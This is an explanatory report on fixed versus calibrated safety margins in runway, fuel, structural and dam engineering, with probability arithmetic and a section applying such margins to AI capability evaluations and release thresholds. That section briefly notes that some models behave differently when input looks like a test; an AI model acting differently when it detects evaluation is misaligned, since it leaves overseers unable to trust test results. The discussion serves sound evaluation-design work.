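# Fixed safety margins in engineering and in AI release decisions

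## What a fixed margin is and where it is used

A safety margin is the amount people provide beyond what they calculate they will need. Engineers add margins to strength, airlines to fuel and governments to budgets. In many of these cases, a rule sets the margin in advance as a percentage.

For example, an airliner's crew might calculate from the aircraft's weight, the wind and the state of the runway that the aircraft needs 1,500 m to stop. The rule for arriving aircraft adds 15 per cent, so the crew must have at least 1,725 m of runway. A 1,700 m runway is too short under the rule, although the crew's calculation has the aircraft stopping with 200 m to spare.

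The 1,500 m is the *calculated requirement*, the amount of runway, strength, fuel, money or mass that a calculation gives before anyone adds a margin. The 15 per cent is a *fixed margin*, a multiplier that a rule sets in advance and applies to every calculated requirement of the same kind, however uncertain the case. A crew landing on a dry runway in still air multiplies by 1.15, and so does a crew relying on an hour-old report of slush. If the true distance is longer than the runway, the aircraft runs off the end, an *overrun*. This report also uses the term when a wing meets more load than it can carry or a project spends more than its budget.

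The 1,500 m is a slightly idealised prediction. SKYbrary's *Landing Distances* (2025), an article in an online aviation safety reference, divides a landing into the distance flown from a point 50 feet above the start of the runway to touchdown, a short transition while the brakes and other devices take effect, and the full braking distance. The calculation assumes that the aircraft starts at the correct height and speed and that the pilot follows the prescribed technique. According to the article, a perfect landing is "virtually impossible" in practice and any deviation from the ideal adds to the distance, so actual landings tend to be longer than calculated.

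The alternative to a fixed margin is a *calibrated margin*, whose size is based on the recorded or estimated errors of similar calculations. Airlines may use one for contingency fuel, the fuel they carry in case a flight burns more than planned. Under the UK Civil Aviation Authority's guidance, *GM2 CAT.OP.MPA.181 Fuel or energy scheme*, an airline can compare planned with actual fuel use on past flights and carry enough extra to cover 99 per cent of the deviations. The extra is larger when actual fuel use differs more from the plan. For flights of less than two hours, the guidance also adds a fixed margin of 3 per cent of trip fuel to the calibrated one.

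Fixed and adjustable margins can both come from data. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Draft Fuel Implementation Manual* (2025), an advisory document outside the formal rules, explains that the agency's basic fuel scheme comes from a large-scale analysis of industry-wide data, while an individual scheme comes from an operator's own data. A fixed percentage may therefore have fit the average airline fairly well when regulators chose it. It is fixed because it no longer changes with the record of a particular airline, aircraft or route.

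### Multipliers and added constants

*Landing Performance Assessments at Time of Arrival (Turbojets)* (2006), an alert to airlines from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defines a safety margin as the runway left beyond the actual landing distance, and allows it to be a fixed distance or a percentage. A 15 per cent margin is 150 m for an aircraft that needs 1,000 m, 225 m for one that needs 1,500 m and 360 m for one that needs 2,400 m. A fixed margin of 225 m would be the same for all three. According to the trade publication AIN (2006), the FAA wanted the percentage because it adds more distance as the runway length needed goes up.

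That is the right behaviour if the errors grow in the same way. The error from weak braking roughly does, since weak braking stretches the whole braking run, but a late touchdown can add as much distance to a short landing as to a long one. An airliner crossing the start of the runway at 70 metres a second uses up 140 m if it floats for two extra seconds, which is nearly all of the margin on the 1,000 m landing and well under half of it on the 2,400 m landing.

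Regulators also use constants. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/1387* (2019) requires an aircraft that has lost an engine en route to be able to clear all terrain near its track by at least 2,000 feet, however high the terrain is. The UK CAA's *AMC6 CAT.OP.MPA.181 Fuel or energy scheme* allows contingency fuel to be 3 per cent of trip fuel (if a suitable airport lies along the route), enough for 20 minutes' flying, or a statistical amount. At a steady rate of burn, 3 per cent of trip fuel lasts 20 minutes on a flight of about eleven hours, so on shorter flights the fixed 20 minutes is the more cautious of those two options.

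### The margins in use

The best-known fixed margin is the *factor of safety* for aircraft structures, which is the ratio of the load a structure must survive to the limit load, the highest load expected in service. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Factor of safety* sets this ratio at 1.5 for large aircraft unless another rule specifies otherwise, so a part with a limit load of 100 tonnes must survive 150 tonnes.

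*White Paper on Factors of Safety*, a NASA review by Raju, Stadler and colleagues (2012), points out that many textbooks outside aerospace define the factor of safety by the load the part can actually bear. If the part in the example fails only at 165 tonnes, its factor of safety is 1.5 to an aircraft designer but 1.65 under the textbook definition. Aerospace engineers express the surplus strength as a separate figure, the "margin of safety", which is 0.10 here. A margin of safety of zero means that the part meets the factor of 1.5 exactly.

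Landings have two fixed margins, which multiply different distances. The eCFR's *Airplanes*, the section of the US federal rules on landing limits for turbine-powered airliners, allows take-off only if the aircraft could stop within 60 per cent of the runway at its destination, which is equivalent to multiplying its stopping distance by 1.67. If the forecast is for a wet runway, a jet normally needs 115 per cent of that runway length, which raises the factor to about 1.92. The stopping distance is taken from the flight manual and is based on test flights on a dry runway. The test pilot brakes as hard and as early as possible, so the distance is shorter than airline crews achieve in normal operations.

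The 15 per cent margin on arrival is added to a more realistic distance, calculated for the conditions at the time, so the 1.67 factor is less generous compared with 1.15 than it looks. In an example with invented distances, the rule requires 1,833 m of dry runway before take-off for an aircraft with a flight-manual distance of 1,100 m. If its realistic distance on the day is 1,500 m, it needs 1,725 m on arrival. Under UK CAA's *AMC1 CAT.OP.MPA.303*, the British guidance on the arrival check, meeting the larger factor on a dry runway also satisfies that check. The 15 per cent margin is binding in Europe. In the United States it was still a recommendation in March 2019, when FAA's *Landing Performance Assessments at Time of Arrival* replaced the agency's 2006 alert.

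| Use | What the margin multiplies | Fixed margin | Source of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft structure | Highest load expected in service | 1.5 | Code of Federal Regulations |
| Spacecraft structure (metal) | Highest load expected in service | 1.4 | NASA standard, described by Raju and colleagues |
| Landing, check before take-off | Flight-manual distance | 1.67 for jets; about 1.92 if wet | eCFR; European Commission |
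| Landing, check on arrival | Distance expected in current conditions | 1.15 | European Commission (binding); FAA (advice) |
| Contingency fuel | Planned trip fuel | 1.03 where a suitable airport lies en route | UK CAA |
| Project cost | Estimated cost | A percentage reserve that varies by sponsor | Funding bodies' own rules |
| Spacecraft mass | Estimated mass | A percentage that varies by design stage | Space agencies' design rules |

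A figure of 5 per cent for contingency fuel also appears in EASA's *AMC and GM to Part-CAT* (2022).

The calculated requirement also contains margins. When a European airline calculates the landing distance before take-off, it may count at most half of any headwind, which shortens a landing, and must count at least one and a half times any tailwind, which lengthens it. The factor of 1.67 is then applied to a distance that already includes a margin, so an outsider who sees only that factor cannot tell how much protection the whole procedure gives.

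### What a margin may have to cover

Return to the 225 m of extra runway. Several quite different things could use it up:

- *Scatter.* Two crews fly the same approach in the same aircraft, and one of them touches down later.
- *Bias.* The calculation comes out short every time, as the flight-manual distance does when airline crews try to match it.
- *Wear.* The brakes or tyres are no longer as good as the ones in the tests.
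- *Human error.* Somebody enters the wrong weight, or selects reverse thrust late.
- *Model error.* The theory behind the calculation is wrong, for instance in how it treats braking on standing water.
- *The unknown.* Something happens that nobody thought to include.

A margin that suits one of these errors may be useless against another. Scatter has a typical size, which can be estimated from records. Bias uses up part of the margin on every landing until someone corrects the calculation. A mistaken input can cause an error larger than any percentage in the table. The FAA's 2019 alert gives multipliers for crews who have only the flight-manual distance, and each multiplier already includes the 15 per cent. For a jet without reverse thrust, the multiplier is 2.6 on a smooth wet runway with good braking and 5.1 where braking is poor. A crew that expects good braking and meets poor braking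 has therefore allowed about half the runway that the agency would advise, and the 15 per cent margin covers only a small part of the shortfall.

Regulators seldom state which of these a margin is for. The text of the 1.5 rule gives the number and the load to multiply, but no reason. The European article on the arrival check gives no reason either. Supporting documents contain more explanation. In the 2006 alert, the FAA explained that the large margin before take-off allows for the gap between test flights and ordinary operations, along with many other variables. That margin therefore covers both bias and scatter, but the FAA did not state how much of it is for each.

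Raju and colleagues are the most explicit about what the factor of safety covers. They say it accounts for "uncertainties and unknowns", and that engineers choosing it should weigh the type of load, defects in workmanship, variation in materials, the limits of the methods of analysis, how much testing has confirmed the design, and whether a failure would be catastrophic. But they say the factor is not designed for uncertainty about external loads, major variation in material properties, or poor understanding of how the structure might fail. The first exclusion is surprising, because the factor multiplies the load. The last rules out much of what a layman would take "unknowns" to mean. NASA's own specialists therefore do not think an engineer can rely on the 1.5 to cover a way of failing that nobody has studied.

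### Where a margin could apply to an AI model

Developers of advanced AI systems face a similar decision. Before releasing a model, they run *capability evaluations* to measure what it can do. Testers set the model tasks, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software or planning a laboratory procedure, and score the results. Some developers have published *capability thresholds*, which are levels of ability at which they say stronger safeguards or a halt is needed. The threshold corresponds to the end of the runway, and the measured ability corresponds to the calculated landing distance. The equivalent of an overrun is a model whose true ability is above the threshold although the tests measured it as below.

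Test results can understate a model's ability because testers see only what it does with the prompts, tools, computing time and further training they gave it. Getting a model to show its full ability is called *elicitation*, and it is never quite finished. A model that fails a task in one attempt may complete it in one of twenty, or once it has software to run its own code, and after release a great many users will try things the testers did not. Some models also behave differently when the input looks like a test. Tests can overstate ability too, if the model saw the questions during training. Still, a failed task is generally weaker evidence of inability than a completed task is of ability, because the testers may not have found the way to bring the ability out.

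A fixed margin could go in three places.

**Training compute between tests.** Full evaluations take time, so a developer may run them at set intervals of *effective compute*, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Suppose the developer believes that a model would need at least eight times the effective compute of the last one tested to cross a threshold. With a margin of two, it tests again at four times. If each doubling of effective compute raises ability by the same amount, a fixed multiplier on compute gives a fixed additive margin on ability.

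A developer can apply a margin to a test score by acting on a result below the one it associates with the threshold. The gap between the two is a *safety buffer*. If a score of 60 per cent would mean danger, a margin of 1.5 means acting at 40. The arithmetic works less well than it does for runways because a percentage score stops at 100. A model that scores 70 would have a margined score of 105, which is meaningless. Going from 40 to 60 also may not take as much added ability as going from 60 to 80. A *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. It has no such ceiling, so multiplying a horizon of four hours by 1.5 gives six hours, but it has yet to be shown that errors in measuring horizons are about that large.

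A fixed margin can be applied to an estimated probability of harm. Suppose a developer will accept a risk of at most 1 in 1,000 and its analysts estimate 1 in 2,000. Multiplying the estimate by 1.5 gives about 1 in 1,333, so the model passes. But an estimate for an event that has never been observed could plausibly be too low by a factor of ten, in which case the true risk is 1 in 200. A multiplier of 1.5 sounds substantial for an aircraft wing, but it gives almost no protection against an error that large.

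### The question and the evidence that bears on it

The most direct evidence of whether fixed margins prevent overruns or only make people feel safe would be a comparison of true requirements with calculated ones. For example, flight recorders could show the distance each aircraft really needed in 10,000 landings. If 300 aircraft needed more than the calculated distance, but only 4 needed over 15 per cent more, a 15 per cent margin would have prevented 296 overruns on runways of the minimum length. If 250 of the 300 needed over 15 per cent more, the margin would have prevented only 50. Comparisons of similar operations with and without the margin would also be evidence, as would tests in which engineers load structures until they break.

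A clean safety record is weak evidence that a fixed margin is large enough. Most runways are longer than the rule requires, so an aircraft that needs 1.3 times its calculated distance usually stops in time anyway, and nobody learns that the margin was too small. A single overrun is also weak evidence that the margin is inadequate, since the same margin may have prevented many others.

*False assurance* is confidence that a margin creates but the evidence does not support. Signs of it would include crews or managers skipping a check because the margin was there, using up the margin with a heavier load or a tighter budget, or relying on it against an error it was never meant to cover. The same margin can give both real protection and false assurance if it stops the many small overruns and people trust it to stop the rare large ones as well.

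The closest equivalent to a flight recorder for an AI model is a later, better test of the same model. If researchers with more time and better tools find that the model is much more capable than it appeared in tests before release, the difference is the error that a safety margin would have had to cover.

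## What probability theory says about a fixed factor

How often a fixed margin fails depends on the size of the errors it has to absorb. An engineer who knows how true requirements scatter around calculated ones can easily calculate the chance that an error will exceed the margin, or the margin needed to reduce that chance to a chosen level.

### The overrun formula

The ratio of the true requirement to the calculated one measures the error in a calculation. If a crew calculates that an aircraft needs 1,500 m of runway and it actually needs 1,650 m, the ratio is 1.10. If a rule multiplies every calculated distance by a factor *k*, and the runway is only as long as the rule requires, an aircraft overruns whenever its ratio is greater than *k*.

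The next step needs an assumption about how the ratio varies from case to case. Engineers often assume a *lognormal* distribution, in which the logarithm of the ratio follows the ordinary bell curve. It suits a ratio, which can't fall below zero, and it arises when many small influences multiply one another. Two numbers describe it:

- The median, *b*, measures bias. Half of the true requirements are more than *b* times the calculated ones, so an unbiased calculation has a *b* of 1.
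- The log-spread, *s*, is the standard deviation of the ratio's logarithm. Small values can be read roughly as percentages. With *b* = 1 and *s* = 0.10, about two thirds of true requirements fall within 10 per cent or so of the calculated ones.

The ratio exceeds *k* exactly when its logarithm exceeds ln *k*. On the bell curve, ln *k* lies (ln *k* − ln *b*)/*s* standard deviations above the middle. If Φ(*z*) stands for the share of a bell curve below *z* standard deviations, the chance of an overrun is

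*P* = 1 − Φ((ln *k* − ln *b*) / *s*)

For a 15 per cent margin, *k* is 1.15 and ln *k* is about 0.14. Suppose the calculation is unbiased. With a spread of 0.05, the margin equals 2.8 standard deviations and about 0.3 per cent of cases overrun. With a spread of 0.10, it equals 1.4 standard deviations and 8 per cent overrun. With a spread of 0.20, 24 per cent overrun. Under the same margin, a fourfold increase in spread therefore raises the overrun rate about ninetyfold.

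Bias causes more overruns. If the true requirement is typically 1.3 times the calculated one (*b* = 1.3) and the spread is 0.10, about 89 per cent of cases overrun. The margin would have to double to cover even the typical case. Such a bias could arise when a calculation assumes more grip than a wet runway offers.

To find the factor that allows one overrun in 1,000, look up the point on the bell curve with one thousandth of the area beyond it, which is 3.09 standard deviations, and solve for *k*:

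*k* = *b* × e^(3.09 *s*)

| Median *b* | Log-spread *s* | Overruns with a factor of 1.15 | Factor needed for 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.3% | 1.17 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 8% | 1.36 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 24% | 1.86 |
| 1.3 | 0.10 | 89% | 1.77 |

A factor of 1.15 meets the target only if the calculation is unbiased and its spread is below about 0.045. Some tests of AI ability may well be much less certain, with two thirds of true values lying between half and double the calculated one. The spread is then about 0.69, and the factor needed is 8.5.

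Soil engineers use the same mathematics. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *ETL 1110-2-547*, a technical letter, treats strength and load as separate lognormal quantities and calculates a *reliability index*, the number of standard deviations between the expected state and failure. When scatter is moderate, the spread of the ratio of strength to load is roughly the square root of the sum of their squared spreads. If strength varies by 20 per cent and load by 15 per cent, their ratio varies by about 25 per cent.

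A worked example in *Probabilistic Limit State Analysis* (2019), a chapter in the Bureau of Reclamation's US government manual on dam safety, shows how engineers can estimate the spread. Water stands at the top of a levee and presses upwards through a layer of clay at the levee's foot. The clay lifts if the pressure gradient across it exceeds 0.85, and the calculated gradient is 1.17. The engineers raise and lower each uncertain input by one standard deviation, record how far the gradient moves, and combine the results. The log-spread is about 0.25, nearly all of it from uncertainty about the thickness of the clay, which is 8 feet give or take 2. The chance of lifting is 87 per cent. An unbiased calculation with that much spread would need a factor of about 2.2 to reduce the chance of failure to one in 1,000. Drilling more holes to measure the clay might be a cheaper way to reach that target.

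### Where a multiplier is the wrong form

The formula assumes that errors grow in proportion to the calculated requirement. When engineers know one part of a load well but not another, multiplying the total by a fixed factor can give very uneven protection.

*The Problem of Structural Safety with Particular Reference to Safety Requirements* (Ebner, 1957), a paper for a NATO research group, discusses this problem for aircraft in gusts. Suppose the aircraft's weight puts a load of 1 unit on the wing in level flight, and the strongest expected gust adds or removes 1.5 units. An upward gust brings the load to 2.5, and a factor of 1.5 raises the required strength to 3.75, enough for a gust 83 per cent stronger than expected. A downward gust brings the load to −0.5 and the required strength to −0.75, enough for a gust only 17 per cent stronger than expected. The margin is smaller because the weight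 and the downward gust partly cancel, and the factor multiplies only the remainder. Ebner argued that a factor meant to guard against stronger gusts should multiply only the gust's part of the load, which would require a strength of −1.25 in the downward case.

He also pointed out that a safety factor on the highest single load may do little to prevent damage from repeated loads. Metal can crack after many loads that are each far below its breaking strength. In endurance tests by the German engineer Gassner, stronger aluminium alloys resisted repeated loads no better than weaker ones, so designers who used the extra strength made parts that wore out sooner. By Ebner's account, the factor on the single load would have had to rise from 1.5 to 2.3 for one high-strength alloy.

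Another difficulty is that errors may have a heavy tail, which means that extreme errors are much more common than the bell curve implies. Suppose that 99 landings in 100 have a spread of 0.05, but in the hundredth somebody has entered a wrong figure and the spread is 0.5. A reviewer who looked at 50 landings would probably see none of the bad ones and would calculate that a factor of 1.17 was enough for one overrun in 1,000. The factor actually needed is about 1.9. For one overrun in 10,000, the reviewer would calculate 1.20, but the factor needed is 3.2.

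An engineer can avoid assuming any particular shape of distribution, using methods of the kind treated in Elishakoff's book on safety factors and reliability, but the required factor is then much larger. If all that is known is that the ratio has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the factor must be about 4.2 for a standard inequality to guarantee at most one overrun in 1,000, compared with 1.36 under the lognormal assumption. A modest factor therefore appears sufficient mostly because of an assumption about rare cases, for which there is the least data.

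Margins can also accumulate within one calculation, as happens when a landing distance already contains an allowance for wind. For example, a calculation might multiply three inputs, each with a spread of 0.05 and each handled by a specialist who adds 17 per cent to keep the risk at 1 in 1,000. The three margins multiply to about 1.59. If the errors are independent, they tend to offset each other, so a factor of 1.31 would have been enough for the whole calculation, and the actual chance of an overrun with 1.59 is about 1 in 23 million. If all three errors have the same cause, they rise together and the full 1.59 is needed. Anybody who wants to trim a stack of margins needs to know which case applies and cannot work that out from the total.

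### Slopes with equal factors and unequal risks

Soil and rock are a useful test of fixed factors because engineers apply similar factors to very different ground. For a slope, the factor of safety is the resistance to sliding divided by the force that causes it, so a factor of 1 means the slope is about to slide. A minimum of 1.5 is common for dams that hold mine waste.

According to the Bureau of Reclamation, a steep slope of dry sand or gravel may be very unlikely to slide even with a safety factor below 1.2, because the friction between grains varies little. A cutting in soft, saturated clay needs a much higher factor to be equally safe. The Bureau also compares two cases with the same average resistance and sliding force, and therefore the same average factor. The chance of failure is about 0.001 when the forces are well known and about 0.04 when they are poorly known.

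The National Research Council's *Probabilistic Methods in Geotechnical Engineering* (1995) warns that even within a single structure, equal safety factors against two ways of failing can correspond to significantly different probabilities of failure. A dam with a factor of 1.5 against both sliding and water damage may be much more likely to fail in one way than the other, but an engineer who sees only the factors would have no reason to address either risk first.

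Duncan's remedy, proposed in *Factors of Safety and Reliability in Geotechnical Engineering* (2000), is to keep the conventional factor and calculate a simple reliability figure beside it. The only additional inputs are the standard deviations of the soil properties, which engineers can estimate from data they already collect.

*Probability and Risk of Slope Failure* (Silva, Lambe and Marr, 2008) relates the factor of safety directly to an annual probability of failure. The relationship is based on historical records and expert judgment, because the records alone were too sparse. It depends on the standard of engineering, which the method divides into four levels, from "best" to "poor".

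*The Use of the Silva-Lambe-Marr Method for Estimating the Annual Probability* (Emerman, 2022) shows how much the standard of engineering can change a dam's estimated chance of failure, even when its factor of safety stays the same. The report covers two dams that hold waste from the Copper Mountain mine in British Columbia. Emerman scored their engineering in five areas, including site investigation, testing and construction, and placed it between "average" and "above average". One dam had calculated factors of safety of 1.3 to 1.4, and his best estimate of its chance of failure was 0.4 per cent a year. If the owners raised all future engineering to the highest standard and the factors stayed the same, his estimate would fall about twentyfold, to 0.018 per cent.

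These estimates are much less reliable than a count of failures. Emerman assigned the scores himself, wrote the report for the Confederated Tribes of the Colville Reservation, and opposed raising the dams any further. He compared his combined estimate for the two dams, 0.45 per cent a year, with the historical failure rate of tailings dams in British Columbia, which was about 0.17 per cent a year, or 0.34 per cent for two dams. The comparison gives some support for the overall level of his estimates but does not confirm the gap between good and ordinary engineering. Moreno and Kendall, in *Revisiting Probability of Failure vs. Factor of Safety*, consider the Silva method useful for screening but warn that it could mislead when owners use it to argue that a dam's risk is acceptably low.

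In *Reliability Applied to Slope Stability Analysis*, Christian, Ladd and Baecher (1994) found that probabilistic methods work best for comparing risks and are much less successful at determining the absolute chance of failure. By that standard, Emerman's comparison of the same dam under two levels of engineering is more trustworthy than his conclusion that its chance of failure exceeds the guideline limit of 1 in 100,000 a year. The comparison is enough to show that slopes with equal safety factors can have very unequal risks, even if nobody can say exactly what those risks are.

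### When the calculation itself is wrong

So far the spread has represented uncertainty in the inputs, such as the thickness of the clay. The theory or the model may also be wrong, and more data on the inputs will not reveal that error.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how this limits the confidence that anyone can place in a very low estimate of risk. Suppose a report concludes that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the soundness of the argument. The full probability is

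P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

The report gives only P(*X* | *A*). Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is flawed. The second half of the formula then contributes one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate. Refining the report's estimate to one in a trillion would barely change the total, because the second half would still contribute one in a million.

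Ord and colleagues cite evidence that helps judge whether one chance in 1,000 of a serious flaw is reasonable. One estimate is that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also cite hospital studies in which roughly 1 to 2 per cent of drug administrations involved a dose error. Neither figure applies directly to physics or engineering, as they acknowledge for the retractions, but one in a billion would require an error rate far lower than either.

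They apply this reasoning to the safety cases for two particle colliders: the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva, their main test case, and an earlier machine in New York. For the New York collider, physicists had estimated the chance that it would produce a destructive form of matter at under two in a billion per year. The argument took about 30 steps. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of containing one, more than a million times the estimated risk. Two other researchers did find a flaw after the collider had been running for five years, but it turned out to be harmless, since their corrected bound on the risk was lower than the original. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes the same point about the Geneva collider, for which a physicist had spoken of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰.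 A number like that is far more likely to be wrong than the event it describes is to occur.

The error caused harm at Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in March 1954. The designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, and the bomb produced 15. According to Ord and colleagues, the designers understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. Multiplying the top of the predicted range by 1.5 would have prepared the designers for only 12 megatons. They needed a factor of nearly 1.9 on the top of the range, or 3.75 on the bottom. Repeating the calculation with slightly different inputs would not have revealed the error, because every version would have left out the same reaction.

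The formula for overruns also leaves out the chance that the model is wrong. For a factor of 1.5 and an unbiased calculation with a spread of 0.10, it gives about 1 overrun in 40,000. If there is also a 1 in 100 chance that the model is wrong and true requirements are typically double the calculated ones, the chance of an overrun rises to about 1 in 100. Raising the factor from 1.5 to 1.7 lowers the formula's estimate to 1 in 18 million but leaves the real chance only slightly below 1 in 100. The extra margin helps much only when the factor passes 2, and an engineer who doesn't know what the mistake is can't know that the factor needs to be that high.

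Ord and colleagues argue that when a risk estimate is close to zero, a flawed argument is more likely to have understated the risk than overstated it, because nearly every alternative estimate is higher. They accept that for moderate estimates the error could just as well go either way. They also consider that their own argument might be wrong. Even someone who gives it only a 10 per cent chance of being right should raise an estimate of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

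Their practical advice is to look for a second argument that does not share the first one's assumptions. A later safety analysis of the Geneva collider did this for black holes. It argued that they would evaporate, that any that didn't could not do harm without leaving signs elsewhere, and that the survival of dense stars ruled out the dangerous kinds. If one of these arguments fails, the next still excludes some of the dangers it was meant to rule out. For a bridge or a runway, a physical test would serve as the second argument, because it can expose a wrong model and a larger multiplier can't.

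### Reliability-based design and partial factors

*Reliability-based design* starts from a target chance of failure, such as one in 1,000 over a structure's life. The engineer assigns a probability distribution to each load and strength, calculates the chance that load exceeds strength, and adjusts the design until that chance meets the target. This produces a calibrated margin, so two beams with the same expected load can have different amounts of surplus strength if one load is harder to predict.

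The usual tool for complicated structures is Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for every input, repeats this thousands of times, and calculates the proportion of trials that fail. The Bureau of Reclamation cautions that this accounts only for uncertainty in the inputs. It leaves out errors in the method of analysis and misunderstandings like the one the Castle Bravo designers made. The Bureau also notes that one widely used program reports a failure probability of zero if no trials fail. But 10,000 trials without a failure are consistent with a failure probability of about 3 in 10,000.

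A full analysis of every beam and foundation would be expensive, so most building codes use *partial factors*, which divide the single multiplier into several. Missouri S&T's *Allowable Stresses and Loads*, a teaching page, gives the usual American form. One factor multiplies the structure's own weight, a larger one usually multiplies the loads that come and go, and another reduces the calculated strength. With illustrative factors of 1.2, 1.6 and 0.9, a bridge that weighs 80 tonnes and carries 20 tonnes of traffic needs a calculated strength of (1.2 × 80 + 1.6 × 20) / 0.9, or 142 tonnes. A light footbridge that weighs 20 tonnes and carries 80 tonnes of people needs 169 tonnes. A single factor of 1.5 would require 150 tonnes for both, even though the weight of concrete is much easier to predict than the weight of a crowd.

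GeoPrac's *LRFD for Geotech* (2007), a practitioner's note, gives another reason to split a single safety factor into separate ones. Designers of drilled foundations commonly use a single factor of 2.5, and nobody can say how much of it allows for the concrete and how much for the ground. With separate factors, an engineer who tests the ground more thoroughly knows which factor the tests might justify changing.

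Once a code prints partial factors, they are fixed margins again. Code writers may have calibrated them to a target for typical structures, but an unusual structure gets the same numbers. *Reliability based structural design* (Vrouwenvelder, 2014) describes this simplified approach as the one in daily use. It says that a full probabilistic analysis should in principle account for every uncertainty, yet engineers still supplement it with quality assurance and *robustness*, which broadly means arranging a structure so that local damage does not bring down the rest.

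### The case for keeping fixed factors

Doorn and Hansson (2011) argue in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* that computers have not made fixed factors obsolete. They regard probabilistic analysis as particularly useful for setting priorities and for judging how much a safety measure achieves. But in most applications there is too much uncertainty for it to produce an objective probability of failure, and they consider safety factors indispensable against dangers that cannot be given a meaningful probability. Hansson (2006) had made the same argument about safe design generally in *Safe Design*.

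A beam that can carry 50 per cent more than the expected load will survive a 40 per cent overload from snow, a badly parked lorry or something the designer never thought of. A probabilistic analysis accounts only for the hazards that somebody included. With a fixed factor, the engineer also does not need to know the exact spread of a calculation's errors. If the calculation is unbiased and its errors are roughly lognormal, a factor of 1.5 keeps overruns below 1 in 1,000 for any spread up to about 0.13.

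Fixed factors also take less effort to use. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Reliability Analysis and Risk Assessment for Seepage and Slope Stability Failure Modes* (2006) holds that conventional methods have proved safe and economical for routine design, while probabilistic design would need a "huge calibration effort" that nobody had yet carried out. The Corps reserved probabilities for decisions about which existing dams to repair. Clausen and Cantwell, in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, similarly describe the rules as methods for reaching a decision from incomplete data, which people use partly because they are simple and partly because the decision can't wait. On that view, a factor of 1.5 doesn't need to correspond to any particular risk, as long as it produces good decisions with less effort than the alternatives.

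An inspector can check a factor of safety with one division, whereas a probability of failure depends on modelling choices that are hard to see. Cylwik, Beck and Ryan (2018) analysed a 500-metre rock slope three times with identical rock properties, changing only the number of zones into which they divided the rock. The factor of safety was the same each time, but the estimated probability of failure varied eightfold, because the computer draws a separate strength for each zone, and weak and strong zones average out more when there are more of them. As they observe, a practitioner who wanted a lower probability would only need to draw more zones. A factor is harder for people with an interest in the answer to manipulate, which is a real advantage even though a probability takes more information into account.

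One reply is that somebody still has to judge unknown dangers when choosing the size of a fixed factor. A designer who picks 1.5 over 3 is betting that the unlisted hazards will rarely add more than half to the load. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* with decisions about AI, argues more generally that rough and disputed probabilities are unavoidable when doing nothing is one of the options. The *Challenger* engineers had no large trials to rely on either. The reply seems right that a designer must have some idea of how big the unknown errors might be, but it does not show that a calculated probability expresses that idea better than a generous multiplier. It also leaves Doorn and Hansson's claim weakest for small factors. Raju and colleagues reported that NASA's own specialists do not design the factor of safety to cover a poorly understood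 way of failing.

A factor is easy to calculate, but the two numbers that go into it may be hard to check. Early analyses of the Copper Mountain dam gave factors of 1.3 and 1.4. Later ones gave 1.6 and 1.9, which would clear the legal minimum of 1.5. The factors may have risen partly because the later analyses considered a lower dam. But Emerman reports that an official safety review found that the later analyses also assumed much less water in the dam than its instrument readings justified. *Utilization of Factor of Safety in Geotechnical Solutions* demonstrates that engineers can calculate a wide range of reasonable factors for one design, and attributes both overconfidence and waste to misunderstanding of the concept. So a factor can be manipulated too, through its inputs, though there are fewer places to do it.

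Some engineers want to abandon the factor of safety altogether. An older paper, *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design*, argued that because load and strength both vary, their ratio is a distribution, and a single value from it has no engineering significance except to mark the middle. It proposed using the probability of failure instead. At a 2025 conference on mine waste in Brisbane, the consultant Alejo Sfriso made a similar case for dams. "Factor of safety doesn't exist anymore in concrete, steel or bridge engineering," he said, according to SRK Consulting's *Probabilistic Tailings Dam Safety*, and he expected dam engineers to give it up before long. That is an exaggeration if partial factors count, since codes for concrete and steel use many of them. But a factor of safety is an especially poor guide for mine waste dams, because loose, wet waste can suddenly liquefy and lose most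 of its strength. A comfortable factor calculated from the strength beforehand therefore gives little idea of whether the dam would survive.

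## Aircraft structures: load tests and failures in service

An aircraft manufacturer can overload a wing on purpose to find out how much it will bear, which nobody can do with a mine waste dam. The manufacturer builds one airframe that will never fly, bends the wings upwards until they break, and compares the breaking load with the calculated one.

Engineers design an airliner for many situations, such as a sharp pull-up, a gust or a heavy landing, and calculate a limit load for each. Larsen and Raju describe this as the highest load that any aircraft in the fleet should meet in its lifetime, usually 75,000 flights over 30 years, in *Moving Aerospace Structural Design Practice to a Load and Resistance Factor Approach*. The ultimate load is the limit load multiplied by the factor of safety. For a heavy airliner pulling out of a dive, Ebner gives the US limit load as 2.5 times the aircraft's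 weight. With a factor of 1.5, the ultimate load is 3.75 times its weight.

The structure may bend under the limit load but must spring back undamaged. It may stay bent after the ultimate load, but it must hold that load for at least three seconds without breaking. An airliner that has been subjected to 1.3 times its limit load should therefore be able to land safely, but engineers may have to inspect and repair it before it flies again.

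### How the number arose

Most of what engineers know about the origin of the 1.5 factor of safety comes from two men who helped write the American rules, A. Epstein of the Army Air Corps and F. R. Shanley of the civil aviation authority. *Factor of Safety – USAF Design Practice* (Muller and Schmid, 1978) compiled their accounts for the US Air Force.

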